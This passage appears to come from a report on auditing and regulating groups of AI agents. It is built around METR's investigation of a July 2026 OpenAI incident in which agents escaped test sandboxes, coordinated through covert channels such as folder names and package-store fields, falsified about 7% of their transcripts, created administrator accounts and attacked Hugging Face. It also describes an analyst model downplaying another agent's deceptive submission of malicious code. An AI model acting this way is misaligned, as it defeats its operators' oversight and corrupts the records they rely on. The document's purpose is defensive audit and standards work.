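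Even the transcripts in the set had gaps. Some stopped early, and others had lost activity when the agent's virtual computer was reset, so METR estimates that it could see a bit over 90% of board activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators estimated from moments when an agent happened to check the time. In a check on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error of a few minutes can make two messages appear in the wrong order and so reverse an arrow in an interaction graph.

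#### AI analysts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free. They searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. They also turned the 1.2 million entries of the message dump into more than 70,000 messages and files.

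To work out who had influenced whom, the investigators had the model pick out the most important messages each agent wrote or read, then matched the writes with the reads. The resulting database held about 110,000 messages, well above the number on the board, probably in large part because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. It was good enough to show which projects the group was working on, but it is unreliable for counting messages.

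METR calls its AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people could not have read the material in six days.

A more unusual problem was that the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run about 5% of the agents on the board. METR noticed that it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR found no sign that the analysts had lied deliberately,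 but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

#### Falsified transcripts

Agents had partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and an early search for deception had missed them, so the true share may be higher.

A transcript is evidence of what the recording system received, which may differ from what happened. Tamper-evident logging doesn't solve this problem, because a hash chain preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. Investigators need a second record from a system the agent can't control, such as the log of the server that received the command. When an important finding rests on a single transcript, they should say so in their report. They should also be wary of treating a clean transcript as proof of innocence, because agents with more to hide have a stronger reason to falsify their transcripts.

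#### Scope and redaction

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's response. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment for the work.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with over 100 in the private report. It also withheld some figures about the size of the experiments, so readers can't calculate what share of the agents joined the board, though they know that at least tens of thousands ran. In return, METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reported no important removals other than those noted in the text.

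METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This affected some of its judgement calls, it says, though it stands by its conclusions. Even an unpaid auditor will feel some of this pressure if it needs an invitation.

### What a random sample can find

An auditor who can't read everything might read a random sample. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an operator ran 40,000 agents and 3% of them, or 1,200, belonged to a hidden group. The chance that 100 randomly chosen transcripts include at least one member is

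1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The 95% figure assumes that the reader recognises every member on sight. If the reader misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78%. The chance also depends heavily on the size of the group. With 40 members instead of 1,200, the same sample would have less than a 10% chance of including any, and the auditor would need almost 3,000 transcripts to get back to 95%.

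The sample is nearly useless for showing what the members did together. The chance that it contains both ends of a given exchange, meaning the transcript of the agent that sent the message and that of the agent that received it, is

(100 / 40,000) × (99 / 39,999) ≈ 1 in 160,000

Even if every member had exchanged messages with 20 others, the sample would have only about a 7% chance of including both ends of at least one exchange. To have an even chance of including both ends of one particular exchange, the auditor would have to read about 28,000 of the 40,000 transcripts.

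A sample of 100 will thus usually contain about three members that appear unrelated to one another. An auditor who expects isolated misconduct will probably report them as isolated cases.

A better procedure uses the random sample only to find a member and estimate how common members are. The auditor then looks up every channel this member used, collects the transcripts of all agents that wrote to or read from those channels, and repeats the process with those agents' other channels. This finds the connected group quickly, but the agents found this way are not a random sample, so the share of them that misbehaved can't be used to estimate misconduct in other runs. If a channel has a log, the auditor can also sample messages instead of agents and trace each message to its writer and readers, as METR did.

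### Auditors that resemble the agents they audit

Auditing standards usually judge an auditor's independence by who employs and pays the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is not enough when AI systems do part of the auditing, and propose grading three kinds of independence from 0 to 3. The *principal* grade depends on who controls the auditor, the *substrate* grade on which models, tools and hosting the auditor shares with the system under audit, and the *evidence* grade on who could have altered the records without detection.

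| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Another version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
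| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from hardware that certifies which code produced them |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three component grades. A regulator's own auditor gets a 0 if it uses the audited company's model to read that company's self-reports.

By these definitions, METR's investigation scores at most 1, because OpenAI controlled the logs and the AI analysts ran on a model that had taken part. The grade measures independence rather than usefulness, and the investigation was still highly informative.

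Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to a company that audits a purchasing agent. An internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs would catch and report 5.9% of the faults in two of the four fault classes and none in the other two. An external firm using the same model family on witnessed logs would catch and report 8.9% in its worst class, and an internal team with a different model and certified records would catch and report 51.6%.

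These figures follow from assumed values, not measurements. The 5.9%, for instance, ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions. The model may also overestimate the benefit of changing vendors, since Gorbett and colleagues gained little by pairing different model families. Its more dependable result is that hiring an outside firm helps little if the firm's AI has the same blind spots. The grades also work poorly as pass marks, because the internal team, with an overall grade of 1, outperforms an audit graded 2 on all three scales (51.6% to 45.8%).

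### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is persuasive because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

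Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication.

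A developer's right to redact can greatly limit what an audit reveals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions were important, but readers can check little of its reasoning.

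OpenAI grants narrower access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

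Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell what it couldn't examine.

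Access alone would not have been enough to recognize the collective in July. OpenAI's staff had full access and saw the message board, but did not treat the agents as a group. None of the four questions that Apollo lists is specifically about groups of agents, although its work on internal deployment could reveal such a group. To find a collective, a resident evaluator would need permission to follow agents from one project into another, and into shared services that belong to neither.

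### Audits across several operators

When a group's members belong to different companies, each company holds only part of the interaction graph, so none can inspect the whole system alone. Reid and colleagues describe this as a loss of "unilateral reach". Companies also have good reasons not to pool their logs, which may contain customers' data and trade secrets.

One solution is an auditor that all the companies trust. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so METR could compare the companies without revealing their secrets to one another. METR assessed the risks at each company and did not trace agents from one company to another, but the same arrangement could support a joint investigation.

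Companies can also give an auditor fingerprints of their messages instead of the messages themselves. Suppose a manufacturer's agents sent 500 messages to a supplier's agents. Each company gives the auditor a list of fingerprints, and 480 match. The auditor then asks about the other 20, which may have gone astray or been deleted by one company. Each message needs a random number attached before either company fingerprints it, because otherwise the auditor could guess a short message such as "approve" and check the guess against the fingerprint.

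This method reveals little of what the agents wrote, but it shows how often two companies' agents communicate, which may be sensitive. It also can't detect a message that both companies left out of their logs, or one sent through a channel neither logged. The companies would still have to agree in advance on when the auditor may open the messages behind a suspicious pattern.

### When reviewers have too much to read

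Lotfi and colleagues point out that one agent may take thousands of actions while a person reviews only a handful of its decisions. Adding AI analysts moves the bottleneck to reading their analysis. METR's analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of their twelve searches. Two of those three covered large joint projects and team structure, which are central to an audit of a group.

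In the earlier example of 40,000 agents, suppose a monitor flags 90% of the 1,200 members and wrongly flags 5% of the other agents. That produces a queue of 1,080 correct flags and 1,940 false ones. At ten minutes per flag, five reviewers reading for six hours a day would need about 17 days. By comparison, the agents in the July incident went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours.

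Reviewers can go faster, but an operator should measure how many more problems they miss when they do. The usual method is to plant known problems among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch at different workloads. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray images baggage screeners see.

Suppose the reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted cases when they spend ten minutes on each, but only 9 of 20 when they spend two and a half. At the faster pace, they finish the queue in about four days. But even if they never accuse an innocent agent, the share of cleared agents that are members rises from about 5% to 23%. The operator can then decide whether to hire more reviewers, run fewer agents, or pause the agents until someone has read their flags.

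Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give both an auditor's detection rate and its false-flag rate, because an auditor can catch every fault by flagging everything. Few auditors seem to have these figures. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

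When an audit covers a group of agents, the planted test cases must span several agents' logs. A tester might put a request in one agent's log, a reply in another's and the resulting action in a third's, with no entry alarming on its own. A reviewer who considers each log separately will miss this case, so the test should count it as caught only if the reviewer connects all three entries.

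## What published standards and guidance require of agent groups

An auditor can fault a firm for missing misconduct spread across three agents' logs only if some requirement obliges the firm to look for it. Governments and industry bodies have published much security guidance for AI agents since late 2025. A requirement in that guidance applies to a group if every agent could pass a separate check and the group could still fail. Requiring a separate key for each agent is a requirement on single agents, because forty agents with forty keys satisfy it. A requirement to stop agents leaving each other notes applies to the group, because compliance depends on what passes between them.

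### The October 2026 key practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) deals more directly with unplanned groups of agents than any other US document. NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure) published it three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

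The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what earlier US documents called artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to make this change. An "SI agent" is any AI agent, however capable.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes voluntary federal guidance and calls it the most detailed so far on securing test sandboxes. Johnson also reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, said that summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

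#### What counts as an incident

The agencies define an *SI control incident* as an occurrence in which "one or more SI agents" take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, but they must be intended to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A *near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

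Because the definition allows an incident to involve more than one agent, an operator can record the July attack as one incident involving about 700 agents. Otherwise, the operator might file 700 separate reports.

The definition doesn't cover everything a group can do wrong, however. Here is how it seems to apply to some of the cases discussed earlier:

| Case | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
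| The July 2026 attack | Yes | Nobody told the agents to leave their sandboxes, and they defeated OpenAI's controls to do so |
| The first notes in OpenAI's package repository, in May | Probably a near-miss | Agents were trying to get around their limits and telling others what they needed |
| Three hospital agents that together identify a patient | Doubtful | The result breaks a policy, but each agent did what it was told |
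| Fifty hijacked agents that export 10,000 records | Probably not | An attacker gave the instruction |
| Nine agents that all choose the same server | No | No agent got around a policy or control |

The definition fits the hospital case poorly, because it is hard to call any of the agents' actions uninstructed. It works much better for groups whose members misbehave than for groups whose members all behave properly and still cause harm.

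It also makes the classification depend on how the incident started. In July, some agents joined the attack because other agents urged them to. The agents urging them were neither the operator nor clearly an adversarial source, so the conduct still counts as uninstructed. If an outsider had planted the first message through a prompt injection, the agents might have done the same things, but the agencies would not treat the injected actions as the primary cause of a control incident. A responder who sees hundreds of agents attacking a server may not learn for weeks which of these happened. Until then, it is sensible to respond to both in the same way.

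The agencies explain in a footnote that an AI system is the *source* of a control incident, whereas an information system is the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. In July, OpenAI had a control incident that caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident need not involve computer security, for example if agents make unauthorised payments or move machinery.

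The definition refers to "the operator", which works well for one company's sandbox. When a group's agents belong to several companies, each company would have to ask whether its own agents had compromised its own policies. A company whose agent only relayed a message might reasonably conclude that it had no incident to report.

#### Which practices reach coordination

The ten practices follow the stages of an incident:

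- Prepare: (1) technical controls and (2) the readiness of staff
- Detect: (3) monitoring for unexpected activity and (4) securing the monitors themselves
- Respond: (5) evidence and (6) shutdown
- Recover: (7) stronger containment before agents resume
- Report: (8) coordinating with affected parties, (9) notifying government and (10) informing the public

Practice 1 explicitly covers coordination between agents. Under item 1.2, organisations should, where possible, use single-use infrastructure and limit agents to intended channels "to prevent unauthorized coordination". Under item 1.4, they should identify, map and restrict unauthorised communication and "persistence mechanisms", which are ways for an agent's access or work to continue after the agent stops. Item 1.4 emphasises channels through which agents could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

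Both items pass the test for a requirement on a group. An assessor can't check item 1.2 by looking at one agent, but could put two agents in separate sandboxes and see whether either can leave something the other can read.

The other nine practices apply to groups because an incident, as defined, can involve many agents. Practice 2, for instance, includes setting severity scores for incidents and near-misses, running drills, and creating a channel for outsiders to report problems. An operator that followed practice 6 would have to be able to shut down every agent involved in an incident.

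These practices would probably have helped at OpenAI. The package repository outlasted the agents that used it, so it wasn't single-use. The credential for installing packages also let agents write files, which conflicts with item 1.1, on giving agents only the access they need. If the credential had been read-only, the agents could not have used it to post notes, even if nobody at OpenAI had imagined a message board. Agents started new boards the day after OpenAI resumed its tests, the kind of repeat that practice 7 is meant to prevent.

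Item 1.2 restricts which channels agents can use, but agents can still plan something harmful in a channel that their operator approved. If a firm gives its coding agents a group chat and the agents use it to agree on hiding failed tests, the firm has complied with item 1.2. Other items, such as the one on clear instructions about the bounds of a task, might still apply. The words "where possible" also let an operator decide that separating its agents is too inconvenient.

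NIST, NSA and CISA link most items to an outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used general guide. They link item 1.2 to PR.IR-01, which covers protecting networks from unauthorised access and use. That outcome doesn't quite fit, because the agents that wrote the first notes in May already had valid credentials. The Framework was written to deal with intruders and careless staff, so it has no outcome dedicated to coordination among authorised users.

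Johnson picks out several of the agencies' recommendations about people. The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor the models under test, although METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies had come to do almost exactly that because there is so much data to read. The agencies also want companies to write shutdown policies for when to take a model or a test offline, and want executives to be briefed on the relevant risks before they help decide whether to pause or restart a project. The briefing matters for groups of agents because involving OpenAI's leaders in early July would have achieved little unless someone had also told them about the message board.

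### The guidance from six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, led the writing of guidance on agentic AI with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers systems of "one or more agents", which includes planned groups. Like the key practices, it is voluntary.

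The six agencies describe the dangers of agent groups more fully than the US document does. Under "rogue agents", they warn that one compromised agent can spread false information, exploit other agents' trust, or work through hidden channels, which can lead to "large-scale coordinated misbehaviour that is difficult to attribute and contain". In one of their scenarios, several agents jointly approve payments and an error occurs. Each agent had a narrow role, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can determine which component or design choice caused the error.

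The rogue-agent account starts from a single bad agent, usually one that an attacker has tampered with. The July group had no such agent. The agencies cover cases like the July group's more briefly elsewhere, in a sentence about interactions that "evolve in ways that lead to instability or risky outcomes".

#### Recommendations that apply to the group

Many of the recommended practices, such as giving an agent a cryptographic identity and only the privileges it needs, apply to each agent individually. Others depend on several agents at once.

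The agencies recommend that operators keep unified audit logs of all interactions between agents. These would let an auditor trace most of those interactions, provided the agents use channels that the operator knows about. The agencies also recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs, which would make it harder for them to falsify their own transcripts.

Under the guidance, developers should test agents in groups, through multi-agent red teaming or "chaos testing", which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. They should also evaluate agents with and without others present. This comparison is worth making because the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested caught far fewer sepsis cases in a team than alone. But the guidance sets no group size or length of test, so a developer could run two agents together for an hour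 and claim to have followed it. A test that small could miss problems like the one Paliskara and colleagues found, where some agents became passive only as teams grew.

A registry should list every agent and its authorised role. The operator should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed. In July, these checks would not have affected the message board's ordinary members, because OpenAI had started all of them. They might have blocked the 22 administrator accounts that agents created, if the server had checked each account against the registry.

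The agencies also recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and approval by a human as well when the stakes are high. This is a requirement on the group, because no agent can meet it alone. The agencies don't ask for the approving agents to run on different models, or for anyone to measure whether those agents make the same mistakes, so a firm could comply with two copies of one model that miss the same problems. The recommendation is also in tension with the introduction, where the agencies tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk tasks, though they may expect some organisations not to follow that advice.

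#### Analysing the whole system

The agencies write that "traditional component-level analysis is insufficient" because risks often emerge from interactions between components. This is the closest they come to arguing for assessing groups. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a version of it for security.

STPA starts with the outcomes the whole system must avoid. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to take it, not take it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

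This works well on the hospital case, where the outcome to avoid is a file that identifies the patient. Adding her ZIP code to an empty file is harmless, but it could identify her if the file already contains her date of birth and sex. An analyst who reviews the actions in context should notice this, even though each agent is following its own rules. The method would also flag the agent in July that gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, since any veto would have come too late.

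A related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), applies the same kind of diagram after an incident. Investigators using it would ask why the staff who saw the alert thought it was reasonable to let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June.

Both methods depend on the diagram. An analyst studying OpenAI's test in June would have drawn each agent, its sandbox and the scorer, but probably not a link between agents through folder names. Mapping unauthorised channels first, as item 1.4 of the key practices suggests, would give the analyst a better chance of finding that link. The six agencies place this advice in a section on future risks, for practitioners and researchers to develop, rather than among their instructions for deploying agents today.

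### NIST's unfinished documents

The NIST project most likely to produce detailed controls for groups of agents has not yet published any for firms to comply with. The project began in 2025 and has been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since 20 October 2026. One of its five proposed use cases is for multi-agent systems. By 2 December 2026, the only draft NIST had released was an annotated outline, dated January, for predictive AI, such as software that screens loan applications.

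In its use case, NIST describes multi-agent systems as having agents "working in concert" and operating "cooperatively" towards complex goals. It lists the same characteristics as for single agents, plus the ability to coordinate actions. This description would cover an orchestrator and its sub-agents and, on a generous reading, the July group. It seems to exclude a marketplace of competing agents, and it probably also excludes identical agents that fail together without coordinating.

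The overlay can build on the SP 800-53 catalogue, which already has several controls that suit groups. SC-31, on covert channels, involves finding parts of a system that could carry unintended messages and estimating how much they could carry. Folder names in a shared repository are close to a textbook example of such a channel. AU-6(3) covers correlating audit records from different places, AU-12(1) covers combining them into one time-ordered trail, and AU-16 covers logs that cross organisational boundaries. NIST's three baselines leave out SC-31 and AU-16, so an organisation that simply adopts a baseline won't encounter them, but an overlay could add them.

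Three other NIST documents from 2026 are about agents or incidents but contain no requirements for groups of agents, mainly because they weren't written to set requirements.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, summarises what the public told NIST about the security of AI agents. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards. The document is useful evidence of demand, but it records commenters' views and sets no requirements.

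In November, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a new index of attacks on agentic ones. NIST (2026) intends the draft to give later standards a common vocabulary and is taking comments until 18 December. The taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This works for a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent, but less well for the July group, which had no outside attacker. The key practices, which emphasize uninstructed actions, cover cases like that one.

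NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It identifies future work that includes updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, deployers and users. Both could matter for agent groups with several operators.

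### Singapore, OWASP and the ITU

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations that deploy agents. Much of it concerns individual agents, such as giving each one its own identity and limiting its tools. It also recommends testing agents together as well as one at a time, to find problems such as agents that start competing or a compromised agent that affects the others.

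OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, released a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Three of its ten risks are largely about relations between agents: insecure communication, failures that cascade from one agent to the next, and rogue agents. The list includes suggested mitigations, which a customer could write into a contract. On its own, it is more a checklist for developers than a standard, because it doesn't set a level of security that a group must reach.

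The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, held a workshop that called for security standards for multi-agent systems. The call creates no requirements, but the ITU is one of the few bodies whose standards could apply to operators in many countries.

### Binding rules in Europe and promises in Washington

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law in this area. Its duties concern AI systems rather than agents. A company that sells a pipeline of agents as one product would normally be providing one system, so the duties would cover the whole group.

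For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education, a few provisions cover interactions with other systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse the "interaction with other AI systems". The technical documentation must also describe how a system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems.

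Article 72 is the more interesting of these because the other systems can belong to other companies. But a provider only has to analyse the interaction from its own system's side. A provider of trading software might study how its agents respond to rivals' agents, but no provider has to study the whole market. The provider also decides, at least at first, when the analysis is relevant.

Unlike most of the other documents, the Act requires a conformity assessment with legal consequences. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. European standards bodies are drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to give Article 15 technical detail. Using such a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the system of a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the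 standard covers. The standard's wording would then be very influential, including on whether "system" can mean several agents.

This scheme is hard to apply to an unplanned group. The Act defines an AI system as one *designed* to operate with some autonomy, and it places most duties on whoever puts the system on the market or into service. Nobody designed the July group or put it on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Since most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model, the Act's rules for high-risk systems would probably not have applied to them even if the test had taken place in Europe.

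The United States relies more on voluntary safety commitments, which leading AI companies made under a White House accord of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could easily include controls on groups of agents, since at least four of the six companies have had agents break out of tests or have developed models that can, but nobody outside the process yet knows whether they will.

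### Where the requirements attach

| Issuer and document | Date | Legal force | Unit addressed | Requirement on group conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA, key practices | October 2026 | Voluntary | Operators that train or evaluate agents; one incident can involve many agents | Keep agents to intended channels; map and restrict unauthorised communication |
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, agentic AI guidance | Undated | Voluntary | A system of one or more agents, through its developer, vendor or operator | Unified logs of exchanges; tests with several agents; joint approval of some actions |
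| NIST, multi-agent overlay | Proposed; no draft by 2 December 2026 | None yet | Agents that work together | None yet |
| NIST, draft attack taxonomy | November 2026 | None; a vocabulary | Attacks on agentic systems | None |
| Riggs and colleagues, summary of responses | May 2026 | None; a report of opinions | Agent security in general | None |
| NIST, workshop report | November 2026 | None; a report of findings | Organisations that handle AI incidents | None |
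| Singapore, agentic AI framework | January 2026 | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Test agents together |
| OWASP, agentic top 10 | December 2025 | Voluntary | Applications that use agents | No set level; suggested mitigations for risks between agents |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Binding, with duties that take effect in stages | An AI system, through its provider or deployer | For high-risk systems, resilience to faults from interaction, and analysis of interaction where relevant |
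| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | The companies that signed | Internal-control standards due by 31 January 2027 |

Some published requirements apply to groups of agents as well as to individual agents. The clearest ones cover the connections between agents: which channels they may use, what the operator logs, and whether anyone tests them together. The right-hand column has much less about what a group may do in total or what results it must avoid. A firm could restrict its 50 agents to approved channels, log every message, test the agents together, and still let them export ten times as many records as it intended.

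The documents that deal most directly with agent groups are voluntary. The binding law covers groups mostly when someone sells them as a single system, and it largely excludes tests of unreleased models, where the July group formed.

Almost every requirement is also written for a single organisation and covers only agents it already knows it has. Item 1.4 of the key practices is a partial exception, because an operator that maps its unauthorised channels may discover a group it never planned. When a group's agents are run by several operators, each operator can follow all of this guidance for its own agents, but no requirement in the table makes anyone responsible for the whole group.

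## Requirements a standard for collectives would need

A standard could make the operator of a group of agents responsible for the whole group by giving the operator duties that an assessor can check. Six duties would cover much of what such a standard needs. No published standard contains the sample wordings below, and a standards body would have to settle many details before adopting them.

Two cases can be used to test these requirements. In the first, a retailer's orchestrator passes refund claims to 20 sub-agents, which check orders, look for fraud and send the money. In the second, a laboratory starts 30,000 runs of a security test and intends to keep them separate from one another. OpenAI's July 2026 test was similar to the second case in purpose and scale.

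### When group requirements apply

> Before agents run, the operator shall determine whether any of them could affect another. If so, the operator shall list the channels between them and be able to stop them together. If there is evidence that one agent has acted on something another left behind, the operator shall treat them as one collective until it has shown that they are not.

The first duty depends on what the agents could do, not on what the designers intended. According to the laboratory's design document, the runs are isolated, so a rule that covered only planned groups would never apply to them.

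An assessor would ask which sets of agents the operator decided were not groups, and check some of those decisions against the network settings. The assessor could also give on-call staff an old alert that mentions an improvised message board, and see whether they investigate the agents as a group or close the ticket.

An operator could comply on paper by declaring, without testing, that its agents can't affect one another. Reid and colleagues warn that even a correct declaration can go out of date when a customer sends their own agent.

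One objection is that the rule will group agents that are not coordinating. Identical shopping agents that all order at nine o'clock may look coordinated, and treating them as a collective could shut down a legitimate service or blame one owner for another's misconduct. Listing the channels between agents does not imply misconduct, so requiring it too widely does little harm. Containment should lapse after a few days unless someone finds a channel between the agents and an action that depended on it. Owners should not become jointly liable because their agents were grouped for containment.

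### Every shared channel, intended or not

> The operator shall list every medium in which one agent could leave something that another could detect, including any not meant for messages. For each medium, the list shall state who can write to it, who can read it, what the logs record and who can close it.

In July, agents communicated through more than folder names. METR also found them writing in the "property" fields of stored entries and requesting web pages with made-up names, which the package store saved where others could see them. Agents first noticed one another because the store showed what other users had fetched. An inventory entry that read "package store, for installing software" would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that agents could use the store to communicate.

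The assessor should therefore test the list of channels as well as read it. One method is to put two agents in separate sandboxes, give one a secret word, and ask them to get the word from one to the other by any means. If they succeed through an unlisted channel, the operator fails.

Two independent teams can estimate how many channels a list is missing, though no test can prove that the list is complete. Suppose the first team finds 12 channels, the second finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's channels, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the teams found 14, so about one is still missing. This estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same places, which may well happen if they use the same AI model.

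The list also needs regular updates, because agents can open new channels. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection through which an attacker could send it messages. Closing one channel may not be enough. After OpenAI cleared the first message board in July, the agents rebuilt it using a completely different mechanism, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

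Operators who worry that such a rule obstructs useful cooperation can still keep useful channels open, because the rule requires them to list channels, not to close them all. In one experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, teams that could exchange messages achieved about four times as much as teams that could not. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool and does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. An operator can keep a tool like that open, log it, and close the channels that nobody needs. The operator could also give every agent a way to tell a person that its task looks impossible, since the July board mostly attracted agents that were stuck.

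### A ceiling on the group's total

> The operator shall limit what the group as a whole may spend, export, start and reach. A control that no member can change shall enforce these limits.

A shared counter can handle money and records. Reid and colleagues would also cap the number of sub-agents running at once, their calls to outside services and their computing use. These caps limit the damage from agents that people forgot to stop.

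Limiting what the group can reach is harder, because permissions combine. Suppose one refund agent can read customers' bank details and another can email anyone. Neither can leak the details alone, but together they can if the first can send messages to the second. The assessor should combine the members' permissions with the list of channels and work out what the group can do that no member can do alone. The orchestrator and its sub-agents form 210 pairs, which software can check quickly if the permissions are written in comparable terms.

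An assessor can test a spending limit by sending 50 simultaneous requests when the group is just below the limit. An operator could still pass by setting the limit at ten times the group's normal use, so the assessor should compare the limit with the group's use in past months. The calculation of what a group can reach covers only permissions that the operator knows about, so it would have missed the leaked credentials that agents found online in July.

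### Testing the assembled group

> Before deployment, and after any significant change, the operator shall test the agents together at a realistic scale and duration, with injected faults. It shall record the number of runs, the failures, and the differences between the test and real use.

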